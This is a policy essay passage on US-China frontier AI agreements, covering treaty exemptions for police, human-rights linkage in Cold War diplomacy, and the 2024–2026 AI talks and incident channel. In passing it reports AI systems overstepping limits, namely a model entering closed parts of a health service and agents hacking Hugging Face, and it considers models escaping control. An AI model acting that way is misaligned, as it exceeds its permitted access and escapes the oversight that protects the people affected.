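Project Coast's biological work broke the Biological Weapons Convention, but its chemical work broke no ban on possession because the Chemical Weapons Convention didn't exist yet. Domestic control was one motive for the project, alongside the war in Angola. It may help explain why the state that dismantled its nuclear bombs also made poisons, which are more useful than bombs against an individual opponent such as a clergyman.

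These cases were chosen because domestic control may have led a government to break a treaty, so they can't show how often that happens. Many repressive governments belong to the Chemical Weapons Convention, and nobody has shown that most of them broke it. But the cases do show that the danger is greatest when what the treaty bans is also effective against the government's own opponents.

Most frontier AI dangers don't fit that description. A model that helps design a pandemic virus or escapes its developers' control is no use to the police. But a model that is very good at hacking could help them. Governments already buy spyware such as Pegasus to read the phones of journalists and dissidents, and a model that could take over a power grid could probably also break into phones. Security ministries would therefore have a strong reason to cheat on a limit on hacking models, and American agencies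 would want such models too.

### What the exemption bought

Supporters of the exemption can argue that without it there might have been no convention. Nearly every government wanted to keep tear gas for its police, and few would have given it up to rid other countries of nerve gas. The US Senate approved the treaty in 1997 with 74 votes, when 67 were needed, so eight more opponents could have defeated it. The convention went on to achieve its main aim. By July 2023 inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes in total.

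I find no good answer to this as a defence of having some exemption.

It is weaker as a defence of the exemption's wording. Some negotiators had proposed tighter language that would still have protected riot police, but the final text was vague because time ran out and a few governments wanted the exemption to cover more than tear gas.

### National security in AI law

The Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, which opened for signature in 2024 and is the first binding international treaty on AI, also has exclusions. It excludes national defence entirely, and a member doesn't have to apply it to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", although those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions.

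The European Union's AI Act, also from 2024, excludes AI systems that governments use "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes, but it does cover ordinary policing. For example, it bans the police from using live facial recognition in public places, except in cases such as a search for a kidnap victim.

The difference would matter for a system like the one in Pudong, which detects both crowds and illegally parked cars. A government could plausibly call such a system "related to" national security, but it could not say the system is exclusively for national security, because it is also used for parking enforcement.

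Neither clause would suit a frontier risk agreement. These laws mainly protect people from harmful uses of AI, so an exclusion leaves some people less protected. A frontier agreement is meant to prevent disasters that cross borders, and a model that escapes from a security ministry is as dangerous to foreigners as one that escapes from a company.

### A narrower exemption for AI

An exemption could protect police secrets without letting the police do what the agreement forbids everyone else. An invented clause might read:

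> Police and security services may run finished models without disclosing their data or targets, unless a model has failed the tests in the annex. Each government shall declare all the advanced chips these services use, and the total shall not exceed 3,000 nationwide. The limit on training and the duty to report incidents apply to every developer and every purpose. This clause lapses after one year unless both governments renew it.

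| Activity | Covered by the exemption? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Searching camera footage for a face | Yes | It needs only a finished model |
| Filtering political posts | Yes, within the chip limit | It is no frontier danger, however objectionable |
| Keeping a watch list secret | Yes | Inspectors don't need the names |
| Keeping the number of police chips secret | No | A large enough number could hide a forbidden training run |
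| Training a very large model for the security ministry | No | It is as dangerous as a company's model |
| Using a model that failed the power-grid test to hack phones | No | The same model could attack another country |
| Losing control of a model in a police laboratory | No | The other government needs the warning |

The clause requires governments to declare quantities, which the chemical weapons negotiators chose not to require for tear gas. It also depends on what the chips do, not on whether an official calls the work policing. It has a one-year limit because a fixed number of chips can do more as methods improve, and because the OPCW's members took 19 years to deal with the Moscow gas.

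Running a model isn't always easy to distinguish from training one. Developers now train models partly by having them attempt huge numbers of problems and rewarding the successes, and most of that computing looks like ordinary use. A police service could save its model's answers and pass them to a company for training. The limit on chips would keep the number of answers small, but inspectors would still need to check what data leaves the building.

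Human rights groups might object that by including the clause, the treaty endorses surveillance. The governments could add a statement that the clause leaves their human rights obligations unchanged, as the Council of Europe's convention does for national security work. That would do little to protect people whose government already ignores those obligations.

The security services might be harder to satisfy. China's Ministry of State Security and the American National Security Agency would both have to give up training very large models in secret, and each would suspect the other of keeping one.

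## Whether to make human rights a condition of agreement

An exemption for police computing would not help the people under surveillance. The United States could try to help them by refusing to sign any agreement on frontier AI until China treats its citizens better.

### How tying issues together changes a deal

Negotiators often combine issues because each side values them differently. Suppose that a limit on AI training is worth 4 to the United States but costs China 1, so China refuses it. Lower American tariffs are worth 3 to China but cost the United States 1, so Washington refuses those. If the two governments trade one for the other, the United States gains 3 and China gains 2. (These numbers are illustrative too.)

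The combination can also deter cheating. If China would gain 3 from cheating and has a 0.3 chance of being caught, a loss of 8 when caught is not enough to deter it, because the expected loss is only 2.4. If the United States would also put the tariffs back, the loss rises to 11 and the expected loss to 3.3, which is more than the gain.

Adding a demand for reform can instead prevent a deal. Suppose a training limit is worth 3 to China and 5 to the United States, so both would sign it. The United States then demands that China also stop censoring political speech. Chinese leaders believe Party rule depends on censorship, and they count giving it up as a loss of 10. The package would leave them 7 worse off than no agreement, so they refuse, and both countries lose the training limit. If the United States had asked only for the release of 50 named prisoners, which Chinese leaders counted as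 a loss of 1, the package would still have been worth 2 to China.

Leaders who accepted a demand for reforms that hurt their interests would also have more reason to break the agreement later. If g, the gain from cheating, is 3 and the expected loss is 4, they keep their word. But if cheating also frees them from the reforms, and that is worth 2 to them, g rises to 5 and they are better off cheating.

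Even a government that cares a great deal about reform therefore risks losing the agreement by demanding reform. If the United States values the training limit at 5 and the reform at 3, and a refusal would end the talks, it should demand both only if it thinks the chance that China will accept is above 5/8. The United States could plan to drop the demand for reform if China refused, but Chinese negotiators who expected this would refuse.

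### Tariffs for emigration

The best-known attempt to make human rights a condition of agreement came during détente, the easing of US-Soviet tension in the 1970s. In August 1972 the Soviet government imposed a heavy tax on educated Jews who wanted to leave for Israel. Senator Henry Jackson responded by proposing to withhold normal tariff rates and government credits from communist countries that restricted emigration. The Soviet government then stopped collecting the tax. Freedman (1982), in *Soviet Jewry and Soviet Foreign Policy*, calls this reversal the most important example up to that time of Soviet sensitivity to Western concern about emigration.

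Jackson's proposal became the Jackson-Vanik amendment to the Trade Act of 1974. A president can waive its requirements, subject to annual review, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *The Jackson-Vanik Amendment and Permanent Normal Trade Relations*.

Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, opposed the amendment but sought a compromise. On 18 October 1974 he wrote to Jackson that Moscow had given assurances that emigration would "begin to rise promptly from the 1973 level", according to the Jewish Virtual Library. Eight days later the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, handed Kissinger a letter disputing this account. Moscow published the letter on 18 December. Kissinger learned of its publication at breakfast with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, who recorded Kissinger's anger (Wilson Center Digital Archive, 1974).

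Gerald Ford signed the Trade Act on 3 January 1975. A week later the Soviet government told Washington that it would not put into force the trade agreement the two countries had signed in 1972, saying that the new conditions violated the principle of non-interference in domestic affairs. Kissinger thought the Soviet government had weighed its total gains from trade against "the intrusions in its domestic affairs", according to the Department of State (1975) transcript of his news conference.

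Those gains had also shrunk, because Congress had just capped new government credits at $300 million, while Soviet leaders had hoped for up to $40 billion, according to the encyclopedia article *Jackson-Vanik Agreement*. Congress had demanded more on emigration and limited the credits at almost the same time, so the Soviet refusal doesn't show which mattered more.

| Year | Jews who left the Soviet Union | What else happened that year |
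|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 14,300 | Kissinger makes a surprise visit to China |
| 1972 | 31,300 | Washington and Moscow sign a nuclear arms agreement |
| 1973 | 34,800 | Israel and Arab states go to war |
| 1974 | 20,200 | Congress passes the Trade Act |
| 1975 | 13,209 | Moscow rejects the trade agreement |
| 1979 | about 51,000 | Washington and Moscow sign another nuclear arms treaty |
| 1984 | fewer than 1,000 | Nuclear arms talks are at a standstill |
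| 1990 | 213,042 | Washington waives the amendment for the Soviet Union |

The figures up to 1975 come from a paper in the Reagan Library, and other counts differ slightly. Kissinger blamed the amendment for the fall in emigration. JTA's *Kissinger* reports a speech in which he said that Congress had "sharply reduced Soviet emigration" by openly linking it to trade, while other industrial countries provided the credit instead.

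But about two-thirds of the fall in emigration between 1973 and 1975 came in 1974, before the amendment took effect. Soviet leaders had good reason to let more people leave that year, because doing so would have strengthened Kissinger's case against the amendment, yet emigration fell by 42 per cent. The Arab-Israeli war of October 1973 had probably made Israel less attractive to emigrants. The amendment may explain some of the further fall in 1975.

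Freedman argues that relations with the United States were the main influence on Soviet emigration policy in the 1970s. On his account, Moscow let more Jews leave when it wanted American grain, technology or arms treaties, or feared an American alliance with China. He acknowledges that other analysts put Soviet domestic politics first, and that nobody could be certain until the archives opened. *Jackson-Vanik Agreement* similarly credits the amendment with lasting influence, because emigration soared in 1978–79 and 1989–91, when Moscow again wanted trade benefits. By 1990, though, Mikhail Gorbachev was relaxing many other controls, so the hope of lower tariffs was at most one of his reasons for allowing emigration. George H. W. Bush granted the waiver only that December (Fitzwater, 1991, *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on Trade With the Soviet Union*).

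### Kissinger's case against the amendment

Kissinger was willing to make trade depend on how Moscow behaved abroad, but not on how it treated its own citizens. In a September 1974 statement, he argued that a network of agreements would give the Soviet Union more to lose by returning to confrontation (Department of State 1974). In the compliance condition, this means he wanted to raise L.

He pointed out that the United States had not raised Soviet domestic practices when it negotiated the 1972 agreements, and argued that adding a condition afterwards made it look unreliable. He also thought the leverage was small, because more than 100 countries already had the tariff treatment on offer and American credits were a tiny fraction of the capital available to the Soviet Union. He said private appeals had already helped raise Jewish emigration from a small number to tens of thousands.

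If Congress attached human rights conditions to an AI agreement that a president had already signed, Chinese officials would reasonably become less confident that Washington keeps its promises.

Kissinger's claim that trade gave little leverage is hard to reconcile with an earlier warning. In March 1974 he had told senators that the proposed trade barriers could bring the collapse of détente and a greater risk of nuclear holocaust, according to JTA's *Kissinger; Dire Consequences if Congress Erects Trade Barriers Against USSR* (1974). If the trade benefits mattered little to Moscow, withholding them should not have been that dangerous. In the end, the Soviet government gave up the trade agreement and continued the nuclear weapons talks.

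### Carter's letter and the Moscow talks

During the 1976 election campaign, American go-betweens assured Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev that Jimmy Carter's talk of human rights was only rhetoric, as The Moscow Times' *To a Historian, the Breakdown of US-Russian Relations Looks Eerily Familiar* (2024) recounts. But on 5 February 1977, about two weeks after taking office, Carter wrote to Andrei Sakharov that human rights were "a central concern" of his administration. A Chronicle of Current Events' *Sakharov statements, Oct ’76-Feb ’77* (2024) reproduces the letter.

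Brezhnev complained to Carter on 25 February that he was corresponding with Sakharov, "a renegade" who had declared himself an enemy of the Soviet state. At the end of March, Secretary of State Cyrus Vance took two proposals on nuclear arms to Moscow, and the Soviet government rejected both. The timing makes it look as if Carter's letter to Sakharov wrecked the talks.

The documents suggest that Carter's arms proposals did more damage than the dispute over human rights. *Letter, Secretary Brezhnev to President Carter* (1977) is mostly about missiles and bombers, and human rights come up only near the end. Ford and Brezhnev had agreed at Vladivostok in 1974 on the outline of a treaty limiting each side to 2,400 long-range missiles and bombers. Carter proposed much deeper cuts at once or, failing that, signing the Vladivostok terms and postponing the dispute over American cruise missiles and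 a new Soviet bomber. A week before the Moscow talks, Dobrynin told Vance that neither proposal gave a real basis for agreement, according to his record in the Wilson Center Digital Archive (1977).

Carter (1977), in *SALT Negotiations With the Soviet Union*, told reporters that he had no evidence of a connection between human rights and the failure of the arms talks, since Brezhnev had delivered his statement on human rights in a separate meeting. Carter had an obvious interest in saying so, but blaming the failure on a principled letter rather than on his own arms proposals might also have protected his reputation. In his memoirs, quoted in the Office of the Historian's *January–May 1977*, he calls those proposals Brezhnev's "primary objection".

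The National Security Archive's *SALT II and the Growth of Mistrust* gives weight to both causes. It says the treaty was 95 per cent ready when Carter took office, and that Moscow saw his proposals as throwing away years of work. The human rights campaign added to the mistrust, partly because Carter did not criticise China as loudly. According to Time's *After Moscow's Frost, a Thaw in Geneva*, when the arms talks resumed in Geneva that May, Vance avoided the press and the administration had become quieter about human rights. Because the administration's approach to the talks and its tone on human rights changed together, the thaw doesn't show which cause mattered more. The two sides signed the treaty in 1979, but Carter stopped seeking Senate approval after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan.

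Carter never made the treaty depend on Soviet human rights, so the episode is evidence about how public criticism affects arms talks, but not much evidence about how a formal condition would. The criticism also didn't protect the people it was meant to help. Soviet police arrested Yuri Orlov, who led a group in Moscow that monitored human rights, five days after Carter wrote to Sakharov.

### Helsinki and Reagan

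Orlov's group took its name from the Helsinki Final Act, which the United States, Canada, the Soviet Union and 32 other European states signed in August 1975. Moscow wanted Western acceptance of Europe's post-war borders. In return it promised to respect human rights and make it easier for divided families to reunite. The bargain resembles the exchange of a training limit for tariffs, because Soviet leaders evidently thought they would give up very little by making the human rights promises. The text was not legally binding, and the signatories also promised not to intervene in each other's internal affairs.

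The promises caused Moscow more trouble than it expected. Citizens in several communist countries cited them in complaints to their own governments, and Western diplomats raised violations at the follow-up meetings. In *The Helsinki Effect* (2001), the political scientist Daniel Thomas argued that the agreement helped bring down communist rule. Sceptics give more weight to economic failure and to Gorbachev, and they can point out that the Soviet police had crushed the monitoring groups by the early 1980s.

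Ronald Reagan discussed human rights and arms control at the same summits without making a nuclear agreement depend on Soviet reform. He often preferred to work quietly. In 1983 Moscow let a group of Pentecostal Christians emigrate after they had spent almost five years in the American embassy, and Reagan kept a promise not to boast about it. He signed the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 1987, while the Soviet Union still held political prisoners, and met dissidents in Moscow the next year.

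Western governments did make one military negotiation conditional on human rights. At a meeting in Vienna to review the Helsinki agreement, they pressed Moscow to free prisoners and relax emigration before they would agree to new talks on conventional forces. Moscow released hundreds of prisoners during the meeting, which ended in January 1989. This is the closest Cold War precedent for making an AI agreement conditional on human rights, and it seems to have worked. But Gorbachev already wanted to loosen controls, so he had much less reason to resist the demand than Brezhnev would have had. Historians still disagree about whether Western pressure changed his policy or gave him an argument against opponents of a policy he had already chosen.

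### What the advocates ask for now

Hardly anyone prominent in the AI debate asks for agreements to be strictly conditional on human rights. Wang, a human rights researcher, accepts that catastrophic risks make some cooperation with China necessary, but worries that American negotiators will mistake Beijing's priorities for those of the Chinese people. In a survey she cites, 69 per cent of Chinese respondents said AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35 per cent of Americans. But Chinese censors have removed articles that criticised AI policy, and in 2023 police in Shanghai questioned a man who went to a Halloween parade dressed as a surveillance camera. Wang argues that if talks treat the official view as China's only view, they risk reinforcing the system that silences other views.

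The Human Rights Foundation endorsed her article a week later. It urged "clear-eyed caution" and said that agreeing on guardrails must not mean ignoring censorship, surveillance and repression (HRF, 2026).

Neither Wang nor the foundation says that Washington should refuse to sign until China reforms. Washington could address much of their concern by consulting Chinese exiles and continuing to criticise abuses in public. It is also unclear how far talks between officials would strengthen censorship that Beijing practises anyway. A more serious danger is that Washington will stop criticising Beijing to protect the talks.

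MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want a regular exchange between technical experts, not a negotiation. The experts would discuss a few shared risks, such as hacking, weapons and unreliable models in critical infrastructure. Chip export controls would be off the agenda. Neither government would adopt a safeguard only because the other did, which leaves no room for human rights conditions.

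Their approach suits the lower steps of the ladder, where a government risks little if the other side doesn't follow through. It would not support a training limit, because each government would accept that limit only if the other did. They acknowledge that red lines might come later, once the two sides have built some trust, but the argument over conditions would then start again.

Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, also favours practical cooperation, starting with misuse by terrorists and criminals. Xiao, who is deputy director of CISS, the Tsinghua security institute, argued in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* that governments shouldn't see every part of AI governance as containment or ideological competition. In the September article, Xiao asks governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just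 before a dialogue. This is a mild condition on how the two countries treat each other, not on how either treats its citizens.

Xiao suggests coordinated responses to AI-generated disinformation as one area of possible joint work, but this would need care. Chinese police treated Li Wenliang's accurate warning about a new disease as a false rumour, so American officials who helped to trace fake videos could unknowingly help to trace critics too.

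### Sovereignty and non-interference

The Chinese government regards its treatment of its own citizens as outside any negotiation. Non-interference in internal affairs is one of the Five Principles of Peaceful Coexistence, which China and India set out in 1954 and which Chinese diplomats still cite. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 likewise asks countries to respect each other's sovereignty and opposes using AI to interfere in another country's internal affairs or social system.

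In November 2024 Xi Jinping told Joe Biden in Lima that China had four red lines, two of which were "democracy and human rights" and China's "path and system". At the same meeting the two leaders affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. China's government was evidently willing to cooperate on a danger from AI while refusing to discuss its political system.

China ties issues together when it suits Beijing. It suspended climate talks with the United States in August 2022 because House Speaker Nancy Pelosi had visited Taiwan. Chinese officials would say that Taiwan is an internal affair, so they were responding to interference, not interfering themselves. But the episode shows that Beijing is willing to make cooperation on one issue conditional on another, and objects only to particular conditions.

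The United States has tried a human rights condition on China. The Jackson-Vanik amendment covered China too, so presidents had to renew the country's normal tariff rates every year. In May 1993 Bill Clinton said that the next renewal would depend on progress on human rights, including the treatment of prisoners and of Tibet. Chinese police detained several dissidents around the time of a visit by his secretary of state in March 1994. Two months later, after heavy lobbying by American companies that wanted access to the Chinese market, Clinton renewed the rates anyway and dropped the condition.

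Clinton's threat failed because carrying it out would have hurt Americans too. A threat to abandon an AI agreement over human rights would have the same weakness, since the United States would lose protection against catastrophe. China is also far richer than it was in 1994 and depends less on American goodwill. The chance that Beijing would accept a demand to end political censorship is surely well below 62.5 per cent.

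### Middle courses

Washington could hold human rights talks alongside the AI talks and let each continue if the other fails, much as Reagan did. This protects the AI agreement, but the agreement then gives Beijing no reason to make concessions on human rights. The United States and China held human rights dialogues on and off from 1990 to 2015, with few results. American officials might do better by asking privately for the release of particular prisoners, which is an easy concession for Beijing to make. If they rewarded each release, though, Chinese police would have a reason to arrest more people to trade.

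The US Commerce Department has restricted sales to Hikvision, SenseTime and other Chinese companies since October 2019 because of the surveillance of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. Such export controls keep American companies from contributing directly to surveillance, but they probably prevent little of it, because China makes most of its own cameras and software. Controls on advanced chips would have more effect, but the same chips train frontier models, so Beijing would see the controls as an attempt to hold back its AI industry.

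Washington could respect Xiao's request about timing by keeping its existing controls and not adding new ones just before a meeting. It should not offer to lift the controls on surveillance tools in exchange for restraint on AI. That would give China more to lose by cheating, but it would harm Uyghurs.

A clause could also state that signing endorses nothing either government does at home. Ford did something similar in 1975, when he declared before signing the Helsinki Final Act that the United States still did not recognise the Soviet annexation of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. Washington kept to that position until the three countries regained their independence in 1991. For AI, an invented clause might read:

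> Signing this agreement does not endorse either government's use of AI on people under its rule. Each government remains free to criticise such use and to restrict trade because of it.

Beijing could probably accept the first sentence, which would require it to give up almost nothing. It would resist the second, which matters more because it would stop Chinese diplomats from treating criticism as a breach of the agreement. If China refused, the United States could make the same statement on its own, as Ford did.

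It would be more promising to demand a domestic reform that the agreement itself needs, such as protection for engineers who report a forbidden training run. Chinese legal scholars have already drafted similar protections in a model AI law from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, which would require systems for whistleblowers and impose fines of at least twelve months' wages on companies that retaliate, according to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* (2026). Letting engineers talk to foreign inspectors would be a much bigger step, and the security ministries would certainly object. But this reform would raise p, the chance of catching a breach in time, so Beijing could not fairly dismiss it as unrelated to AI safety.

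### Whether cooperation is complicity

Someone could accept all these calculations and still think it wrong to sign an agreement with a government that imprisons people for their opinions. This objection would apply even if China were certain to comply.

In 1974, Kissinger acknowledged a long-standing American fear that working with communist governments meant condoning what they did. He replied that preserving human life was a moral value too. That is a good defence of an agreement that actually makes a catastrophe less likely, but it doesn't excuse everything a government might do to get one. In July 1975, shortly before the Helsinki summit, Ford at first refused to meet the exiled writer Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn. The Office of the Historian's *Preface* to its Soviet documents describes the controversy. An American president who avoided Chinese dissidents to protect AI talks would be open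 to the same criticism.

The charge of complicity is more serious if an agreement helps the police or the censors. A training limit would help neither, and it would deny the censors better models. The modest exchange that MacCarthy and Schonander propose might help them a little, because it would include alignment methods, which are meant to make a model behave as people intend. Like filters on training data, these methods can serve censorship as well as safety. The harm would probably be small, because researchers publish many of these methods and Chinese companies already censor their models effectively. American experts could reduce it further by sharing tests for dangerous abilities and withholding new ways to control what models say.

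None of this will satisfy people who think that signing with such a government is wrong whatever the consequences. They would also have to reject the American arms treaties with Moscow, and a Chinese citizen could raise the same objection to signing with the United States over its treatment of immigrants. Sakharov did not share their view, though he was living under Soviet surveillance himself. He supported Carter's criticism of the Soviet government, and Time's *Advice on Dissent* excerpted an article in which he advised Carter on how to press for human rights without damaging détente.

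## The US-China AI talks, 2024 to 2026

Carter and Reagan criticised Soviet repression while negotiating over missiles. In the official AI talks with China, American officials seem to have come close to criticising Chinese repression only once, with a phrase in May 2024.

### Geneva and Lima

The two governments held their first meeting on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the American side said afterwards that it had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, but gave no details. Geopolitechs thinks it probably meant surveillance technology, disinformation and human rights, though hacking is another possibility. The Chinese side complained in return about American restrictions on its AI industry, including chip export controls.

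Neither complaint led to anything, and the meeting produced no joint statement or project. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation. China's foreign ministry led the Chinese delegation, which included officials from several agencies. Among them was the CAC, one of the agencies responsible for the censorship that the Americans may have been complaining about.

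Six months later, in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The complaint in Geneva had not prevented this, which is mild evidence for the separability thesis. But the promise required very little, because a leader gains almost nothing by letting a machine launch nuclear weapons without him, and a ruler who has gathered as much power as Xi is unlikely to give that decision away. In the compliance condition, g is close to zero, so Beijing's reputation hardly matters.

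The statement also leaves out a more likely danger. An officer with ten minutes to judge an AI system's warning of an attack might have no time to do anything but trust it, even though he would formally control the decision. A ban on AI throughout nuclear command systems would address this danger, but Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University calls such a ban unrealistic, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

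### Two years without a meeting

Under Biden, the two governments agreed to a second round of AI talks but never held it. Trump returned to office in January 2025, and Geopolitechs describes his administration as lukewarm about reviving the dialogue. Its negotiations with China on AI were mostly about chips and computing power. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that Chinese surveillance or censorship prevented further talks. Neither government faced visible consequences for the missed round, so a promise to meet again gives little assurance by itself that they will.

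Better AI seems to have helped revive the talks. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, a new model, because it was so good at hacking. Bessent mentioned Mythos's jump in ability when he told CNBC in May that "the two A.I. superpowers are going to start talking". That week, a Chinese foreign policy think tank cited the same model in an essay calling AI risk a global problem.

### Beijing, May 2026

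Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. Four days after he left, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that the two presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The spokesman gave no agenda, but *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that Bessent said the governments would set up a protocol of best practices to keep "non-state" actors from exploiting the most powerful models.

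American officials had narrowed what they meant by misuse, at least in public. In Geneva they included the Chinese government among those misusing AI, but in Beijing they spoke of criminals and terrorists, whom both governments can oppose without criticising each other. This made misuse easier to discuss, but it left out anything a government does to its own people.

Trump was less enthusiastic than Bessent. He told Fox News that he wanted some guardrails, but that they were hard to propose while the two countries were competing. Bessent expected talks to start within four to eight weeks, but they took four months to start. Neither government appears to have published a protocol on non-state actors.

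Each side also told its own public that the other needed the talks more. Bessent said Beijing was interested because the United States was ahead. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said Washington had asked for talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. A government that thinks the other side needs the talks more may be quick to leave them.

### New York and Washington, September 2026

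The weeks before the talks were tense. On 8 September, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models by training on their outputs. China called the accusation groundless. According to Gonzalez (2026), in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*, Bessent warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race.

On 20 September Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed a system for reporting AI incidents. China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Economic officials were now in charge, rather than the diplomats and security officials who had run the Geneva talks. They could negotiate AI and tariffs together, which might eventually give each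 side more to lose by cheating. But neither man's job covers policing or human rights, which may be one reason those subjects seem not to have come up.

Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and the governments announced the dialogue and the incident channel in nearly identical words. The United States promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and China promised it "in November 2026", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both texts. Berkowitz reports that the White House also said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese text, published by the state news agency Xinhua, kept the term AI.

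Their militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". This could matter for AI because a malfunctioning drone might look like an attack. But ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes the Chinese statement as one page long with few details.

### What the incident channel leaves open

Two months after the announcement, neither government had publicly explained which incidents it must report. In September Bessent spoke of incidents that could threaten national security, but in November he spoke of serious incidents involving a country's own models. Two incidents from the summer of 2026 show that these criteria differ.

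In June an OpenAI model entered closed parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal exercise. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the model reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). In July a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, according to Lim and Kok. Both might count as serious incidents involving an American model. Neither clearly threatened China's national security, although Chinese developers also publish their models on Hugging Face.

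The phrase "its models" causes another difficulty because Chinese companies let anyone download many of their best models. If criminals in a third country used one to attack a hospital in Ohio, it isn't clear whether Beijing would have to warn Washington, and Beijing might not know about the attack.

EconoTimes also points out that nobody has said publicly who would staff the channel or what a government should do after an alert. American and Soviet negotiators answered similar questions for nuclear accidents over many years. In 1971 the two countries agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of war. In 1987 they agreed to exchange notifications through centres in Washington and Moscow, which are now staffed around the clock. AI officials could easily copy the staffing, but a serious AI incident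 is much harder to define than a possible nuclear detonation.

A channel between governments also depends on what companies tell them. The Australian government learned of OpenAI's June incident only in September. California's SB 53 gives the largest developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents to the state, which is far too slow for an alert meant to prevent a panic. In China, rules in force since November 2025 give most network operators four hours to tell the authorities about a serious cyber incident. Beijing's tight control over companies should help here, because Beijing could have news to pass on sooner, though it might not share it.

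The Soviet government did not tell other countries about the Chernobyl explosion of 26 April 1986 until Swedish instruments detected the radiation two days later. A secretive government can therefore fail to give its neighbours a useful warning, even when they are bound to find out. An AI system that escaped control inside a Chinese company might leave nothing for foreigners to detect until it attacked someone.

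Domestic secrecy also reduces how much the Americans can learn from a lack of alerts. Suppose, for illustration, that they think there is a 10 per cent chance of a serious AI incident in China in any given month. If Beijing would report 80 per cent of such incidents, a month without an alert should lower their estimate for that month to about 2 per cent. If it would report only 20 per cent, their estimate should fall only to about 8 per cent. This does no harm unless the Americans assume that no alert means no incident.

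China's record with other hotlines is discouraging. Lim and Kok recall that American officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Chinese officials may not dare to speak to foreigners before the leadership has settled on a position. If so, the concentration of power at the top is a bigger problem for the channel than domestic surveillance is. A written list of what to report would then help, because officials could send an alert without asking permission first.

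### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

In his New York speech of 10 November, Bessent said he expected the exchange of best practices to cover testing models and keeping human judgement in command of AI, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). EconoTimes notes that China's public summary didn't list these American expectations. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent also warned against illusions about the differences between the countries. Neither account of the speech reports him mentioning surveillance, censorship or human rights.

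Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, according to AsiaOne, Bessent gave CNBC three different descriptions of their agreement on military decisions. He said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement.

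The widest version of the agreement might prohibit the ship-mounted guns that navies have used for decades to shoot down incoming missiles automatically. The narrowest would allow a commander to approve an invasion and leave every later decision to machines.

China's accounts don't confirm any of the three. In the state news agency's report, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi says the two countries should coordinate against the security risks of AI and keep it under human control, but the report doesn't mention a military agreement. The foreign ministry's account doesn't describe any specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi may have agreed to more than his officials published, or Bessent may have made a general remark sound like a promise.

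The missing Chinese statement weakens the commitment, because Xi can hardly lose face at home for breaking a promise that the Chinese press never reported. In Lima, by contrast, the two leaders had affirmed a specific sentence about nuclear weapons. Washington could ask Beijing to publish its own wording of the Shenzhen promise, which would do China little harm if it meant to keep the promise.

It is also unclear whether the AI round due in November took place. The governments had announced no date by 17 November, and neither appears to have announced a separate session since. They may have counted the Shenzhen meeting as that round. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where officials hope to settle tariff cuts and the future of a trade truce that expires on 10 January 2027.

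### What would count as breaking these promises

The governments have not published answers to most of the questions in this table, so the entries are judgements about what the promises imply.

| Commitment | What would break it | Who could detect a breach | What would probably follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans control the use of nuclear weapons (Lima, 2024) | Letting software order a launch | Almost nobody outside the command system | The other side might loosen its own rule |
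| Hold an AI dialogue (Washington, 2026) | Not meeting | Everyone | Very little, as after 2024 |
| Set up a channel for AI incidents (Washington, 2026) | Never opening it, or hiding a serious incident once the governments define one | Anyone, if it never opens; company staff, victims or spies, if someone hides an incident | The other side trusts later silence less and may stop sending alerts |
| Conclude a memorandum on military crises (Washington, 2026) | Endless delay | Both militaries | Complaints, and a greater risk in the next crisis |
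| Exchange testing practices (Bessent's expectation, November 2026) | No breach yet, since China has not publicly promised it | The other side's experts could spot a useless document but not a hidden one | The other side shares less |
| Humans take part in major military decisions (Shenzhen, as Bessent described it) | Starting a major operation without human approval | Officers and engineers, or investigators afterwards | The other military removes its humans too |

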